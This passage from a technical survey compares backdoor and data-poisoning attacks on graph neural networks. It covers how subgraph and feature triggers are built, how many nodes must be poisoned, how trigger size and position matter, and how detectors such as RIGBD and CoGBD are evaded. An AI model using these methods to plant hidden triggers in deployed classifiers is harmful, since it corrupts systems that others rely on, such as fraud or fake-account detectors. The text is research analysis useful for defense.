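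SBA, GTA and DPSBA all overwrite part of the host graph, which makes their success rates harder to interpret. A four-node trigger covers a quarter of an average AIDS molecule. If those nodes include the atoms that determined the molecule's class, the classifier may change its prediction because the evidence is gone, even without a backdoor. *BadImplant*, the January 2026 attack with several target classes, injects its subgraphs and leaves the original structure in place, so the trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the true class. Having several target classes also makes learning harder, since the network has to distinguish the triggers from one another as well as from clean structure. Injection suits such an attack better because overwriting a small graph with several different patterns would leave little of it intact.

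### Small neighborhoods and whole graphs

Attacks on nodes and attacks on graphs differ largely because the network averages different things. A paper in OGB-arxiv has about 14 neighbors. If the network takes a plain average over the paper and its neighbors, one attached trigger node supplies about a sixteenth of the paper's vector after the first round. In Cora, where papers have about four neighbors, it supplies about a sixth. A node with four neighbors is equally exposed in a network of 3,000 papers and in one of 3 million, because the size of the whole graph doesn't affect this average.

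In graph classification, the trigger must still affect the graph's representation after the readout. A mean readout weights all nodes equally, and three trigger nodes make up 19% of an average AIDS molecule but only 0.5% of an average 606-node graph in Xi and colleagues' set of Windows programs. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers therefore need larger or rarer subgraphs in graph classification, which makes the triggers easier to detect. In node classification, they argue, message passing can spread the trigger's signal through the neighborhood and make it less conspicuous.

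A small trigger can succeed even in a large graph. On the Windows programs, GTA's default three-node trigger had an ASR of 100%, and even the universal complete subgraph reached 87.2%. To shift the mean of 606 vectors by a given amount, three nodes must each move about 200 times that amount. This was possible because the attacker could change every feature of the trigger nodes and also controlled the network's weights. Other readouts can make the task easier. If the readout takes the largest value in each position instead of the mean, a single trigger node can determine the result regardless of the graph's size.

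Pooling is therefore a much greater obstacle for an attacker who also wants to avoid detection, because the extreme values that can overcome the dilution are the ones an outlier detector finds. If each trigger node has to look ordinary, the attacker must either alter a larger share of the graph or find a pattern to which the network responds unusually strongly. Detection is also easier in graph classification. A detector for node classification scores each node separately and must pick out a few hundred trigger nodes among tens of thousands of others. In graph classification, the detector can score the graph as a whole, and a four-node trigger replaces a quarter of a 16-atom molecule.

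## How can node features alone carry a trigger?

A trigger subgraph can influence the node it is attached to only through a new edge, which is hard to disguise because an edge, unlike a feature, cannot be changed slightly. Many defenses therefore look for suspicious edges. Edge pruning deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, and RIGBD deletes edges at random and looks for nodes whose predictions then change. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, ran four subgraph attacks on OGB-arxiv and found that each failed against at least one defense. RIGBD, for example, cut the ASR of both UGBA and DPGBA from above 94% to 0%. An attack that changes only the features of existing nodes adds no edges for these defenses to detect.

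### How a changed feature spreads

Leaving aside the learned weights and the nonlinear function, message passing turns each node's vector into a weighted sum of the features around it. Pan and colleagues write the effect of a backdoor attack on node v's vector as

$$\Delta h_v = \sum_{u} \left(\pi'_{vu} - \pi_{vu}\right) x_u + \sum_{u} \pi'_{vu}\, \Delta x_u$$

Here $\pi_{vu}$ is the weight of node u's features in v's vector before the attack, $\pi'_{vu}$ is the same weight afterwards, and $\Delta x_u$ is the change to u's features. A subgraph trigger acts through the first sum because its new edges alter the weights. A feature trigger leaves the weights unchanged, so the first sum is zero and each altered node contributes its feature change multiplied by its original weight $\pi_{vu}$.

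In the earlier line a–b–c, each node averages its value with its neighbors' values. The table shows how much each node's value rises if the attacker adds 6 to a's feature.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After two rounds | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1 |

After two rounds, a retains less than half of the change, and its clean neighbor b has received two-thirds as much as a retains. A trigger on one node can therefore alter the predictions for nodes the attacker never touched, lowering clean accuracy. The dilution is worse for a node with many neighbors. A paper in OGB-arxiv has about 14 neighbors, so it keeps about a fifteenth of the change after one round of plain averaging. *HeteroBA* (2025), a paper on attacking graphs with several types of nodes, makes the related argument that feature-only attacks are less effective where structure strongly affects message passing.

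By the same arithmetic, a defender who deletes clean edges can help the attacker. Without the edge between a and b, node a would keep the full 6.

### Building the trigger in SPEAR

SPEAR, an attack by Ding and colleagues, uses a feature trigger and leaves every edge in place. An earlier feature-trigger attack, NFTA (2023), relies on binary features, and Ding and colleagues note that it also manipulates the graph's structure.

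The attacker first decides which nodes to poison. They train a GNN on the clean graph and calculate the entropy of its prediction for each unlabeled node:

$$H(v) = -\sum_{c} P_v(c) \log P_v(c)$$

$P_v(c)$ is the probability that the GNN assigns to class c for node v. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33. The attacker takes the same number of high-entropy nodes from each predicted class and labels them all as the target class. High-entropy nodes are used because the features of a confidently classified node point strongly to its true class and would compete with the trigger. Including every class helps the victim's network learn to respond to the trigger on any kind of node.

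The poisoned nodes make up 0.5% or 1% of the training graph. Only about 10% of the nodes have labels the victim can train on, so even 0.5% means roughly one poisoned example for every twenty clean ones.

Next, the attacker decides which features to change. SPEAR ranks them with a version of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each member adds. Let r(S) measure how well the GNN predicts the labeled nodes when it can see only the features in the set S. With d features in the full set D, the importance of feature m is

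$$\phi(m) = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{m\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left( r(S \cup \{m\}) - r(S) \right)$$

Suppose there are two features, and r is 0 with neither, 4 with the first alone, 2 with the second alone and 5 with both. The first feature adds 4 on its own and 3 when the second is already there, so its importance is the average, 3.5. The second adds 2 on its own and 1 when the first is already there, so its importance is 1.5. With the 128 features of OGB-arxiv, the sum for each feature would run over 2¹²⁷ subsets, so an attacker has to estimate it from a sample of them.

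The attacker keeps the highest-ranked features they can edit, up to five or 2% of the total, whichever is larger. This limit is five features on OGB-arxiv, ten on PubMed and about 29 on Cora. The positions are the same for every node, because a trigger whose positions varied would be harder for the victim's network to learn.

The trigger itself is adaptive. A surrogate GCN summarizes the node's neighborhood in a vector $h_i$, and a small neural network T turns this into a change that the attacker adds to the node's features:

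$$\tau_i = x_i + T(h_i)$$

The generator T outputs zero for all features except the chosen ones. Unlike UGBA's generator, T takes a node's neighbors into account. This should help because the neighbors will dilute the change to the node's features, and a node whose neighbors strongly suggest another class needs a stronger trigger. As in UGBA, training alternates between the surrogate and the generator.

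A last term in the loss is meant to keep the altered features close to the originals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{sim} = \sum_{v_i \in V_P} -\log\left(1 + \alpha\left(1 - \text{sim}(x_i, \tau_i)\right)\right)$$

As printed, the term has the opposite effect, because minimizing the loss would favor larger changes. With α at 1, the term is 0 for an unchanged node and −0.41 for one whose similarity has fallen to 0.5. The minus sign is probably a misprint, and anyone who reimplements SPEAR from its equations should remove it.

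The limit on the number of altered features also does not limit the size of the change. The trigger in SPEAR, a feature attack, is hardly subtle. In measurements by Pan and colleagues, it left poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv with a feature-based homophily of only 0.09, against 0.81 for clean nodes. If the change is roughly perpendicular to the neighbors' features, the altered vector would have to be more than nine times as long as the original to explain that gap.

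### SPEAR against defenses

The table gives SPEAR's ASR in percent, as Ding and colleagues report it for a GCN victim.

| Defense | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Edge pruning | 97.8 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Outlier removal | 96.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| RIGBD | 91.6 | 95.3 | 96.2 |

RIGBD fails because deleting edges does not remove the trigger. Pruning even raises the ASR slightly on PubMed and OGB-arxiv, which would make sense if a node with fewer neighbors retains more of its own altered features. Outlier removal works best on OGB-arxiv. There, DPGBA, which an attacker trains against an outlier detector, outperformed SPEAR with an ASR of 92.8%. On the same graph, SPEAR reached an ASR of 97.6% against GNNGuard and 96.0% against RobustGCN, two GNNs built to resist manipulation. In most of these tests, clean accuracy stayed within about a percentage point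 of the clean model's.

For these results, Ding and colleagues chose SPEAR's settings separately for each defense, which a real attacker could do only by knowing the defense in advance. They also doubled the share of poisoned nodes from 0.5% to 1% against outlier removal, RIGBD and both robust GNNs. The competing attacks poisoned the same share, so the comparison between attacks is reasonable.

How well a defense works also depends on the graph. Pan and colleagues found that GNNGuard had no effect on SPEAR on OGB-arxiv but held the ASR to between 45% and 70% on Cora, PubMed and Flickr. Their own later defense reduced it to 7% or less on all four datasets.

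Ding and colleagues also removed SPEAR's components one at a time. Withholding neighborhood information from the generator lowered the ASR by 22.5 points on Cora, 4.5 on PubMed and 1.1 on OGB-arxiv. They attribute the large effect on Cora to its simple local structure and high homophily, which make neighbors more informative. Choosing the nodes or the features at random also lowered the ASR, and careful feature selection helped most on graphs with many features.

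### Two clean-label attacks named CGBA

SPEAR requires the attacker to assign labels, which is often unrealistic. Zhang, Ma and Dai give the example of Twitter, which stores its labels for fake accounts in a well-protected internal system. Two groups have designed feature-trigger attacks that leave the labels unchanged. Both named their attack CGBA, for clean-label graph backdoor attack, and presented it as the first of its kind for node classification. One attack copies its trigger from an existing node, and the other learns it.

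Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, find the target-class node with the most neighbors and use its largest feature values as the trigger. The attacker writes these values into the same positions in other nodes of that class. If the node supplying the trigger has the features (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7) and the trigger has two values, a node with (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0) becomes (0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7). To attack a test node, the attacker copies the same values into it. The idea is that large values are closely associated with the class, so the network readily learns to rely on them.

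An attack on a GNN named ChebNet poisoned 4% of the training nodes, using a trigger that covered 5% of the features. The average ASR across target classes was 87.8% on Cora, 98.9% on CiteSeer (another citation network), 89.1% on PubMed and 98.5% on Flickr. The trigger's positions among the features matter a great deal, since putting the same values in random positions cut the ASR from 94.9% to 30.9% for one target class on Cora.

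The Cora result is weaker support for copying than it appears. A 5% trigger covers about 72 features, but a Cora paper has only about 18 nonzero features. The attack fills the gap with random values, so most of that trigger is not copied. With a 1% trigger of about 14 features, the ASR with GraphSAGE averaged 69% across Cora's classes, even though the attacker poisoned 6% of the nodes. Edge pruning then raised it to 87%. Xing and colleagues explain that pruning deletes clean edges and so amplifies the trigger, as the arithmetic above suggests.

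In the other CGBA, by Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, the attacker trains a surrogate GCN on clean data and uses it to score each target-class node:

$$\text{Score}(v) = -\left(m(v) + \beta \cdot \deg(v)\right)$$

m(v) is the surrogate's confidence that v belongs to the target class, deg(v) is its number of neighbors, and β is 0.01. The attacker poisons the nodes with the highest scores. A node with 60% confidence and two neighbors scores −0.62, and one with 55% confidence and ten neighbors scores −0.65. The attacker therefore prefers the node with two neighbors, although the surrogate is more certain about it, because changing it disturbs fewer clean nodes.

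An explanation method then picks the features to change, and a small network learns one universal trigger for those positions. The network's main loss favors trigger values that make the surrogate more confident that the poisoned nodes belong to the target class. Two other loss terms encourage similarity to the original features and to the neighbors.

Xia and colleagues changed 5% of the features and poisoned 2% of the training nodes on Cora and CiteSeer and 1% on PubMed. The ASR ranged from 93.9% to 100% across four kinds of GNN. It was 100% on all three datasets for GraphSAGE, which dilutes a node's own features less. Two defenses that look for dissimilar neighbors lowered the average ASR by less than two percentage points. Xia and colleagues did not test outlier removal or RIGBD.

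Neither paper reports how often an unpoisoned network would assign the triggered nodes to the target class, and for these attacks that baseline could be high. Xing and colleagues copy features that are genuine evidence for the class. Xia and colleagues optimize their trigger against a clean surrogate, so it may also work on a clean victim, which would make it partly an evasion attack. The PubMed setup gives some reason to suspect a high baseline, because Xing and colleagues have only 60 labeled training nodes there. A 4% poisoning rate therefore means two or three nodes, which are very few to learn a backdoor from. On Flickr, poisoning clearly matters, because for most classes the attack did poorly below a 2% poisoning rate and improved rapidly above it.

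### Keeping feature values plausible

An impossible value, such as a fractional atomic number, can reveal a trigger even when the trigger changes only node features. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ABARC, an attack designed to avoid such values. ABARC also extends feature triggers to graph classification.

In graph classification, the attacker picks 20% of the nodes at random and gives them all the same feature values. Each value starts at the graph's average for that feature, and the attacker raises it as far as three constraints allow. The altered feature matrix's cosine similarity to the original must stay above a set threshold, each value must stay within the range found in the graph, and whole-number features must remain whole numbers.

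Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a molecule of ten atoms, where each atom's features are its atomic number, its valence (the number of bonds it forms) and two coordinates. The average atomic number is 1.7. After the search, both trigger atoms have an atomic number of 6, a valence of 1 and the coordinates (15.64, 9.03). The similarity to the original is 0.703, just above this example's threshold of 0.7. All three constraints hold, but the result makes no chemical sense. Carbon (atomic number 6) normally forms four bonds, and the two trigger atoms now occupy the same point. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the valence problem and say that ABARC cannot reach a high ASR if it has to follow valence rules.

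They tested the attack on AIDS, PROTEINS_full and a set of fingerprints represented as graphs, with a looser similarity threshold of 0.5. The attacker had access to 1% of each dataset, about 20 molecules in AIDS and 11 proteins in PROTEINS_full. The ASR was between 96.4% and 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.64 points.

The main defense tested was randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes a majority vote. Each copy lost 40% of its nodes and had 40% of the remaining features set to zero. ABARC's ASR never fell below 93.98% (78 of 83 fingerprints), while GTA's fell to between 71% and 89%. A plausible reason is that each surviving ABARC node still carries the trigger's values, whereas deleting a node from a subgraph trigger also deletes its edges.

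These experiments do not show whether features carry a trigger better than structure does. A version of GTA that optimizes only the edges reached 48% to 62% on AIDS without a defense. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that structure alone is inadequate, but the fixed subgraph of Zhang and colleagues, which also ignores features, reached 98% to 100% on the same dataset.

For node classification, ABARC changes 30% of a node's features and also deletes its edges to dissimilar neighbors, so this version is not a pure feature trigger. In the paper's example, a node loses two of its four neighbors. With plain averaging, the node's own features would then make up a third of its vector after one round, up from a fifth. The ASR on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr was at least 95.9% without a defense and at least 99.3% under randomized smoothing. Smoothing in this setting also deletes edges, which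 may explain why it helped the attack.

### What the attacker must be able to change

The attacks differ in what they require during training. UGBA is included for comparison.

| Attack | Change to each poisoned example | New labels? | Edge changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | Three new nodes | Yes | Adds edges |
| SPEAR | 2% of features, or five if that is more | Yes | No |
| CGBA (copied trigger) | Up to 5% of features | No | No |
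| CGBA (learned trigger) | 5% of features | No | No |
| ABARC, graphs | All features of 20% of nodes | Yes | No |
| ABARC, nodes | 30% of features | Yes | Deletes edges |

On a network where users follow each other freely, an attacker can connect fake accounts to a target account without having access to it. If connections require consent, the target has to accept the request. Editing features is realistic when the attacker owns the node, for example when a fraudster rewrites their own profile to pass a fake-account detector. A feature trigger is of little use against a stranger's account unless the attacker can break into it or alter the stored data.

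Feature attacks require more access when the attacker must poison the training data. SPEAR selects the most uncertain nodes from every class, and someone who controls only a few accounts cannot choose so freely. The attack therefore suits an insider or a dataset supplier better than an ordinary user. The attacker must also be able to edit the test node after the victim has deployed the model.

Edges are sometimes easier to change than features. Ding and colleagues note that an attacker in a payment network can create an edge by sending a small payment, but can hardly edit credit records without raising an alarm. They tested such restrictions by locking a random share of the features. With 95% locked on OGB-arxiv, SPEAR still had an ASR of 95.2%, while UGBA's fell to 69.6%. This test probably understates how well UGBA would do, since someone who opens a new account can fill in most of its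 fields, though not the account's age. When a node's only feature is its number of neighbors, as in the three datasets Zhang and colleagues used in 2021, an attacker cannot add a feature trigger without changing edges.

Benchmark features can also be hard to control. OGB-arxiv's 128 numbers are averages of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings. Adding a word to an abstract shifts all 128 at once, so an attacker who wants to change only five would need access to the stored feature matrix. Each of PubMed's 500 features is the weight of a single word, so an author can influence it more directly.

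Binary features are even more restrictive because the attacker can only switch a value between 0 and 1. Cora's original features record whether each of about 1,400 words occurs in a paper. SPEAR adds arbitrary real numbers to these features, so a check for values other than 0 and 1 would expose the trigger. If the attacker could only add words, adding the 29 that SPEAR's limit allows to a paper with 18 would reduce its cosine similarity to the original to 0.62. Copying the largest values, as Xing and colleagues do, is also meaningless when every nonzero value is the same.

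Xia and colleagues handle binary features by rounding each trigger value to 0 or 1. Their ASR on CiteSeer was still between 96.7% and 100%, but rounding makes small changes impossible. The trigger covers about 185 positions on CiteSeer, where a typical paper contains about 32 of the dataset's words. If half of the trigger positions became 1, the paper would appear to contain nearly four times as many words as before.

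## How large must a trigger be, and how much data must be poisoned?

In node classification, two or three trigger nodes are usually enough, and the better attacks succeed after poisoning about a hundred nodes in a graph of 169,000. Attacks on graph classification generally have to poison a larger share of the data. Trigger sizes are difficult to compare because the term can mean the number of nodes in the trigger, the share of the host graph it covers, or the number of feature values it changes.

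### Nodes, shares and feature values

On Twitter, the default random trigger of Zhang and colleagues has 13 nodes, a fifth of the average graph's 63.1, and edges connect about 62 of its 78 node pairs. About half of all node pairs in these graphs are already connected, so the trigger changes only about 38 pairs, or 2% of the 1,959 in an average graph. On Bitcoin, the three-node trigger changes about two pairs.

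The number of trigger nodes is the same for every graph in a dataset, so the trigger takes up a larger share of smaller graphs. A 13-node trigger, for example, covers two-fifths of a Twitter network that is half the average size. If a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, the attacker replaces the whole graph.

The same number of trigger nodes can also make up very different shares of a graph in different datasets. Three nodes are 19% of an average AIDS molecule but 0.05% of an average Android call graph, which has more than 5,700 nodes. In node classification, the share of the whole graph is a poor measure of trigger size because only a node's neighborhood affects its prediction.

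Counting feature values gives yet another ranking. Cora has 1,443 features in the version that most of these papers use, so an attacker who attaches three new nodes to an existing node supplies 4,329 feature values, plus the new edges. SPEAR, the feature-trigger attack, changes about 29 values and no edges. With ten poisoned nodes, the totals are about 43,000 and 290. The difference in effort may be smaller than this 150-fold gap, since editing an existing node's record can be harder than filling in fake accounts.

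### Trigger size in graph classification

Zhang and colleagues found that the random trigger's ASR rose with trigger size and with density on all three of their datasets. On Twitter, the ASR was 0.82 with a 20% trigger and 0.90 with a 30% trigger, and the larger trigger lowered clean accuracy by 0.03. Going from 20% to 30% increases the trigger from 13 nodes to 19, but it more than doubles the number of node pairs changed, from about 38 to about 83. Part of the gain in ASR probably doesn't come from the backdoor, since overwriting more of a graph also destroys more of the evidence for its true class.

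Density matters for a similar reason. A 13-node trigger with a density of 0.5 would have 39 edges, almost the same as the 41 among 13 random users. Raising the density to 0.8 adds over 20 edges and makes the trigger stand out.

Trigger size matters more when the victim has a defense. A form of randomized smoothing cut the ASR on Twitter by 0.39 for the 20% trigger but by less than 0.01 for the 30% trigger.

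Xi and colleagues varied the trigger size from two to six nodes for GTA and their two universal-trigger attacks. The ASR of all three attacks rose steadily with trigger size, while clean accuracy fell by less than 3.6 percentage points. They suggest that a larger trigger is easier for the network to tell apart from clean structure but takes up more of its capacity. GTA gained the least from larger triggers because a trigger that adapts to each graph already works well when it is small. The same pattern appeared when they attacked a publicly available pretrained model.

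Trigger sizes of two to six nodes are a wide range for small graphs. Six nodes cover 38% of an average AIDS molecule and almost three-quarters of an average graph in the fingerprint dataset, which has about eight nodes. In a Windows program with 606 nodes, they cover 1%. If attack success rises with trigger size on molecules, the reason may therefore be that less of the original molecule is left, while on Windows programs it is much more likely to be the trigger itself.

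### Trigger size in node classification

Xi and colleagues tested triggers of 3 to 15 nodes in node classification. As the trigger grew, the attack success rate (ASR) first rose and then fell slightly. They measured ASR over all unlabeled nodes near the trigger, so a larger trigger has more influence but must also cause more nodes to be misclassified. They argue that the number of surrounding nodes grows faster than the trigger and eventually outweighs the added influence.

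That can happen only if larger subgraphs tend to include better-connected nodes. Otherwise, doubling the number of trigger nodes would at most double the number of nodes within reach. The decline also depends on the measure of success, because an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one node does not need to convert its neighborhood.

The effect of trigger size also depends on how many features the attacker can edit. On the Bitcoin transaction graph, Xi and colleagues compared attackers who could change 1% of each trigger node's features with attackers who could change 50%. At 1%, adding nodes could lower the ASR, because each new node brought more neighbors to influence but had little influence of its own. At 50%, adding nodes raised the ASR, but clean accuracy suffered more. GTA's ASR rose by about 15% as the limit increased from 1% to 50%. An experiment that varies only the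 number of nodes can therefore show the ASR rising or falling, depending on the feature limit.

Dai et al. and Pan et al., who measure success only on the attacked node, varied the number of trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv. The table gives the ASR without a defense, in percent.

| Attack | Tested by | 1 node | 2 nodes | 3 nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | Dai and colleagues | 83.0 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
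| UGBA | Pan and colleagues | 83.5 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| GTA | Pan and colleagues | 93.2 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DPGBA | Pan and colleagues | 92.5 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 97.7 |

The two UGBA curves agree closely. Adding a second trigger node raises the ASR by about 15 points, and further nodes add almost nothing. Dai and colleagues write that the ASR increases with trigger size, but their figures are flat from two nodes on.

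A likely reason is that only one edge connects the trigger to the attacked node. Suppose that node has 14 other neighbors, and the network averages each node's vector with those of its neighbors twice. A single trigger node then supplies 3.5% of the attacked node's final vector. Joining a second trigger node to the first raises the trigger's share to 4.6%, a third raises it to 5.1%, and a fourth to 5.4%. The share stays below 6.7% however many are added, because each additional node can influence the attacked node only through the first.

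Extra nodes can even weaken the attack. Dai and colleagues tested a defense that prunes edges between dissimilar nodes and discards those nodes' labels. UGBA's ASR against this defense was 65.2% with one trigger node, 95.1% with three and 89.0% with five. A five-node trigger can have ten internal edges, compared with three in a three-node trigger, so pruning has more opportunities to break it up.

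Larger triggers can also make poisoned nodes easier to detect. Pan and colleagues measured this with their own defense, CoGBD, which flags the 3% of nodes that fit their neighborhoods worst. CoGBD found 36% of GTA's poisoned nodes when the trigger had one node and all of them when it had two. For UGBA, the share rose from 52% with one trigger node to 90% with three.

They conclude that larger triggers make both poisoned nodes and trigger nodes easier to find, but their DPGBA results contradict this for trigger nodes. As DPGBA's trigger grew from one node to five, the share of trigger nodes that CoGBD found fell from 100% to 18%. In a large trigger, most of a trigger node's neighbors are other trigger nodes, so if these resemble one another, each fits its surroundings well.

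### How few feature values are enough?

Ding and colleagues varied the share of features that SPEAR may change from 0.2% to 15%, with a minimum of one feature. The ASR rose steadily with this limit on PubMed and OGB-arxiv, but they report that the attack was still highly effective on OGB-arxiv at 1%, which is one feature out of 128.

Pan and colleagues also report that SPEAR's ASR rose only from 96.2% to 97.9% as "trigger size" increased from one to five. They do not define what trigger size means for an attack that adds no nodes. The term may mean the number of changed features, since SPEAR usually limits these to five on OGB-arxiv.

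Changing a single feature can be this effective because SPEAR sets no firm limit on the size of each change. The number of changed features is therefore a poor measure of how conspicuous the trigger is. A fair comparison also requires the size of the changes, for instance as a multiple of each feature's normal variation.

The trigger's share of the available information also matters. Ding and colleagues hid a random part of the original features and let SPEAR change its usual number of the rest. With 75% hidden on OGB-arxiv, SPEAR changed five of the 32 remaining features (16%), and the ASR was 99.9%, compared with 97.2% when only 25% were hidden. Clean accuracy fell from 66.2% to 59.7% at the same time, so the model had less useful information from the original features to offset the trigger.

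### How many nodes must the attacker poison?

Dai and colleagues measured how three older attacks depend on the poisoning budget, using three-node triggers against a GraphSAGE model on OGB-arxiv. Two of the attacks, SBA-Samp and SBA-Gen, use random triggers. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 37.4 |
| 240 | 1.7 | 18.1 | 62.4 |
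| 400 | 10.8 | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| 800 | 34.5 | 54.3 | 82.7 |
| 2,400 | 75.5 | 85.9 | 94.8 |

SBA-Samp needs more than 800 poisoned nodes to match what GTA achieves with 80, so a learned trigger reduces the number of poisoned nodes needed at this level of success by roughly 90%. With 160 poisoned nodes and the same kind of victim, UGBA reached an ASR of 91.0%, for which GTA needed somewhere between 800 and 2,400 poisoned nodes.

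A poisoning rate means little unless the paper states which total it refers to. The largest budget, 2,400 poisoned nodes, is 1.8% of the roughly 135,000 nodes in the training graph. But only about a tenth of those nodes have labels, so 2,400 poisoned nodes are about one for every six clean labeled examples, and 80 are about one for every 170.

The figures for the random triggers are also less certain than they appear in the table. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dai and colleagues report 61.0% for SBA-Samp and 70.8% for SBA-Gen with 2,400 poisoned nodes and apparently identical settings. Both are about 15 points lower than in the table, while the figure for GTA is the same.

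Poisoning more data can help an attack succeed despite a defense. When the defender pruned dissimilar edges, SBA-Gen had an ASR of 0.1% with 160 poisoned nodes and 31.2% with 2,400. GTA reached only 1.4% with 2,400, probably because pruning removes its triggers more completely.

Pan and colleagues repeated the budget experiment in 2026 with stronger attacks and found that ASR changed much less with the budget. The results are again ASRs in percent on OGB-arxiv without a defense.

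| Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 95.4 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 96.3 |
| 339 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| 565 | 99.96 | 97.6 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| 1,017 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 97.9 |

Poisoning nine times as many nodes adds less than five points to the ASR of any attack. The GTA column is hard to reconcile with the older results. The victim's architecture explains part of the difference, since GraphSAGE was the hardest of the three victims for GTA in the tests by Dai and colleagues. But they also measured an ASR of only 75.2% for GTA against a GCN, with 160 poisoned nodes. Ding and colleagues report 75.0% against a GCN after poisoning 0.5% of the training graph, or about 680 nodes, while Pan and colleagues report 95.4% with 113. Tuning or implementation differences evidently matter more here than a sixfold difference in the number of poisoned nodes.

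Small differences within a single study are not reliable either. Pan and colleagues report 92.7%, 99.96% and 100% for GTA with the same 565 poisoned nodes and three-node triggers, so a gain of two or three points from a larger budget could easily be due to chance.

SPEAR has the lowest reported budget. Ding and colleagues found that its ASR stayed above 89% on PubMed and OGB-arxiv when they poisoned only 0.05% of the training graph, which is about 8 nodes on PubMed and 68 on OGB-arxiv. With only eight poisoned nodes, SPEAR may be partly an evasion attack, like the clean-label feature attacks. The budget curve starts at 0.05%, so it lacks the result at zero that would separate the effect of poisoning from that of evasion.

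A detector that flags a fixed share of nodes can also miss some when the poisoning budget is large. With three-node triggers, the defender has to find four nodes for each one poisoned, the node itself and its trigger. CoGBD's 3% limit comes to about 4,150 nodes on OGB-arxiv, so it cannot flag them all once the attacker poisons more than about 1,040. With 1,017 poisoned nodes, just under this threshold, CoGBD still found all of UGBA's trigger nodes but only 59% of its poisoned nodes, down from 80% with 113. Even so, UGBA's ASR after the defense was only 5.4%.

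The limit does not explain every missed node. SPEAR has no trigger nodes to count toward it, yet the share of poisoned nodes that CoGBD found fell from 99% when there were 113 to 77% when there were 1,017. When many nodes carry similar changes, the detector's training data contain more examples of those changes, and it may treat them as normal.

### How much data does a graph-classification attack need?

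Zhang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training graphs by default, which is 22 graphs on Bitcoin, 49 on Twitter and 166 on COLLAB. The 5% rate is much higher than the rates in the node-classification attacks, although the number of poisoned examples is similar. The ASR rose with the poisoning rate on all three datasets.

For an attacker who tampers with a pretrained model, the relevant budget is how much data like the victim's they can obtain to prepare the attack. Xi and colleagues varied this amount from 0.2% to 5% of the dataset, starting from a public model pretrained on 456,000 molecules. The table gives the ASR in percent.

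| Victim's task | Attack | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS molecules | GTA | 94.4 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Toxic molecules | GTA | 92.5 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Toxic molecules | Universal, optimized | 78.8 | 86.0 | 94.1 |
| Toxic molecules | Universal, complete | 78.0 | 83.5 | 92.7 |

GTA can work with only 0.2% of the AIDS dataset, or four molecules, because the attacker controls the network's weights. More data mainly makes the attack harder to notice. GTA lowered clean accuracy on AIDS by 1.5 points with 0.2% of the data and by 0.3 points with 5%.

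### Size and budget in federated training

In federated learning, several clients train copies of a model on their own private data, and a server combines the copies into a shared model. *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of trigger size and poisoning rate in this setting. The benchmark, first released as a preprint in June 2023, includes the GTA and UGBA attacks but not DPGBA or SPEAR. By default, one of five clients is malicious, and the ASR is measured only on that client's data.

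One study varied the trigger size in graph classification from 10% to 50% of the nodes, and larger triggers had a higher attack success rate (ASR) with all three GNN architectures. In node classification, it tested triggers of 3 to 10 nodes. Larger triggers raised the ASR against a GCN but lowered it against a graph attention network and GraphSAGE. In a second study, the ASR of UGBA on OGB-arxiv changed little over most of the range of trigger sizes. Both studies suggest that an attacker gains little from large triggers in node classification.

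Liu and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate from 10% to 50% of the malicious client's data. The ASR rose in graph classification but fell slightly in node classification. The node attacks probably gained nothing because they started with a large budget and a high ASR. If the five clients hold equal amounts of data, 10% of one client's data is 2% of the total, which is already a large budget for a node attack. Most of the node attacks in the benchmark had an ASR above 90% at the default settings, while the best graph attack in the same comparison reached 82.2% and had more room to improve. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a higher poisoning rate raises the ASR, without limiting the claim to graph classification.

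## How do the trigger's position and the host graph's structure affect success?

The same trigger can succeed or fail depending on where the attacker puts it. In graph classification, the attacker chooses which part of each graph to overwrite. In node classification, the attacker chooses which nodes to poison and, for a feature trigger, which features to change. The host graph's structure also affects success, because the network must distinguish the trigger from its surroundings.

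### Random, well-connected and dense positions

Zhang and colleagues normally place their random trigger on randomly chosen nodes. They compared this with three other positions: the nodes with the most edges, the nodes with the fewest edges, and the group of nodes with the most edges among themselves. The table gives the ASR.

| Position | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
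| Most edges | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Fewest edges | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Densest group | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.76 |

On Twitter, moving the trigger from random nodes to the densest group made the attack fail on about 130 more of the 245 fake accounts in the test set. ASR fell to 0.28, barely above the 0.24 that the randomly placed trigger achieved without poisoning, so the backdoor practically failed. Clean accuracy was 0.69 or 0.70 in all four cases.

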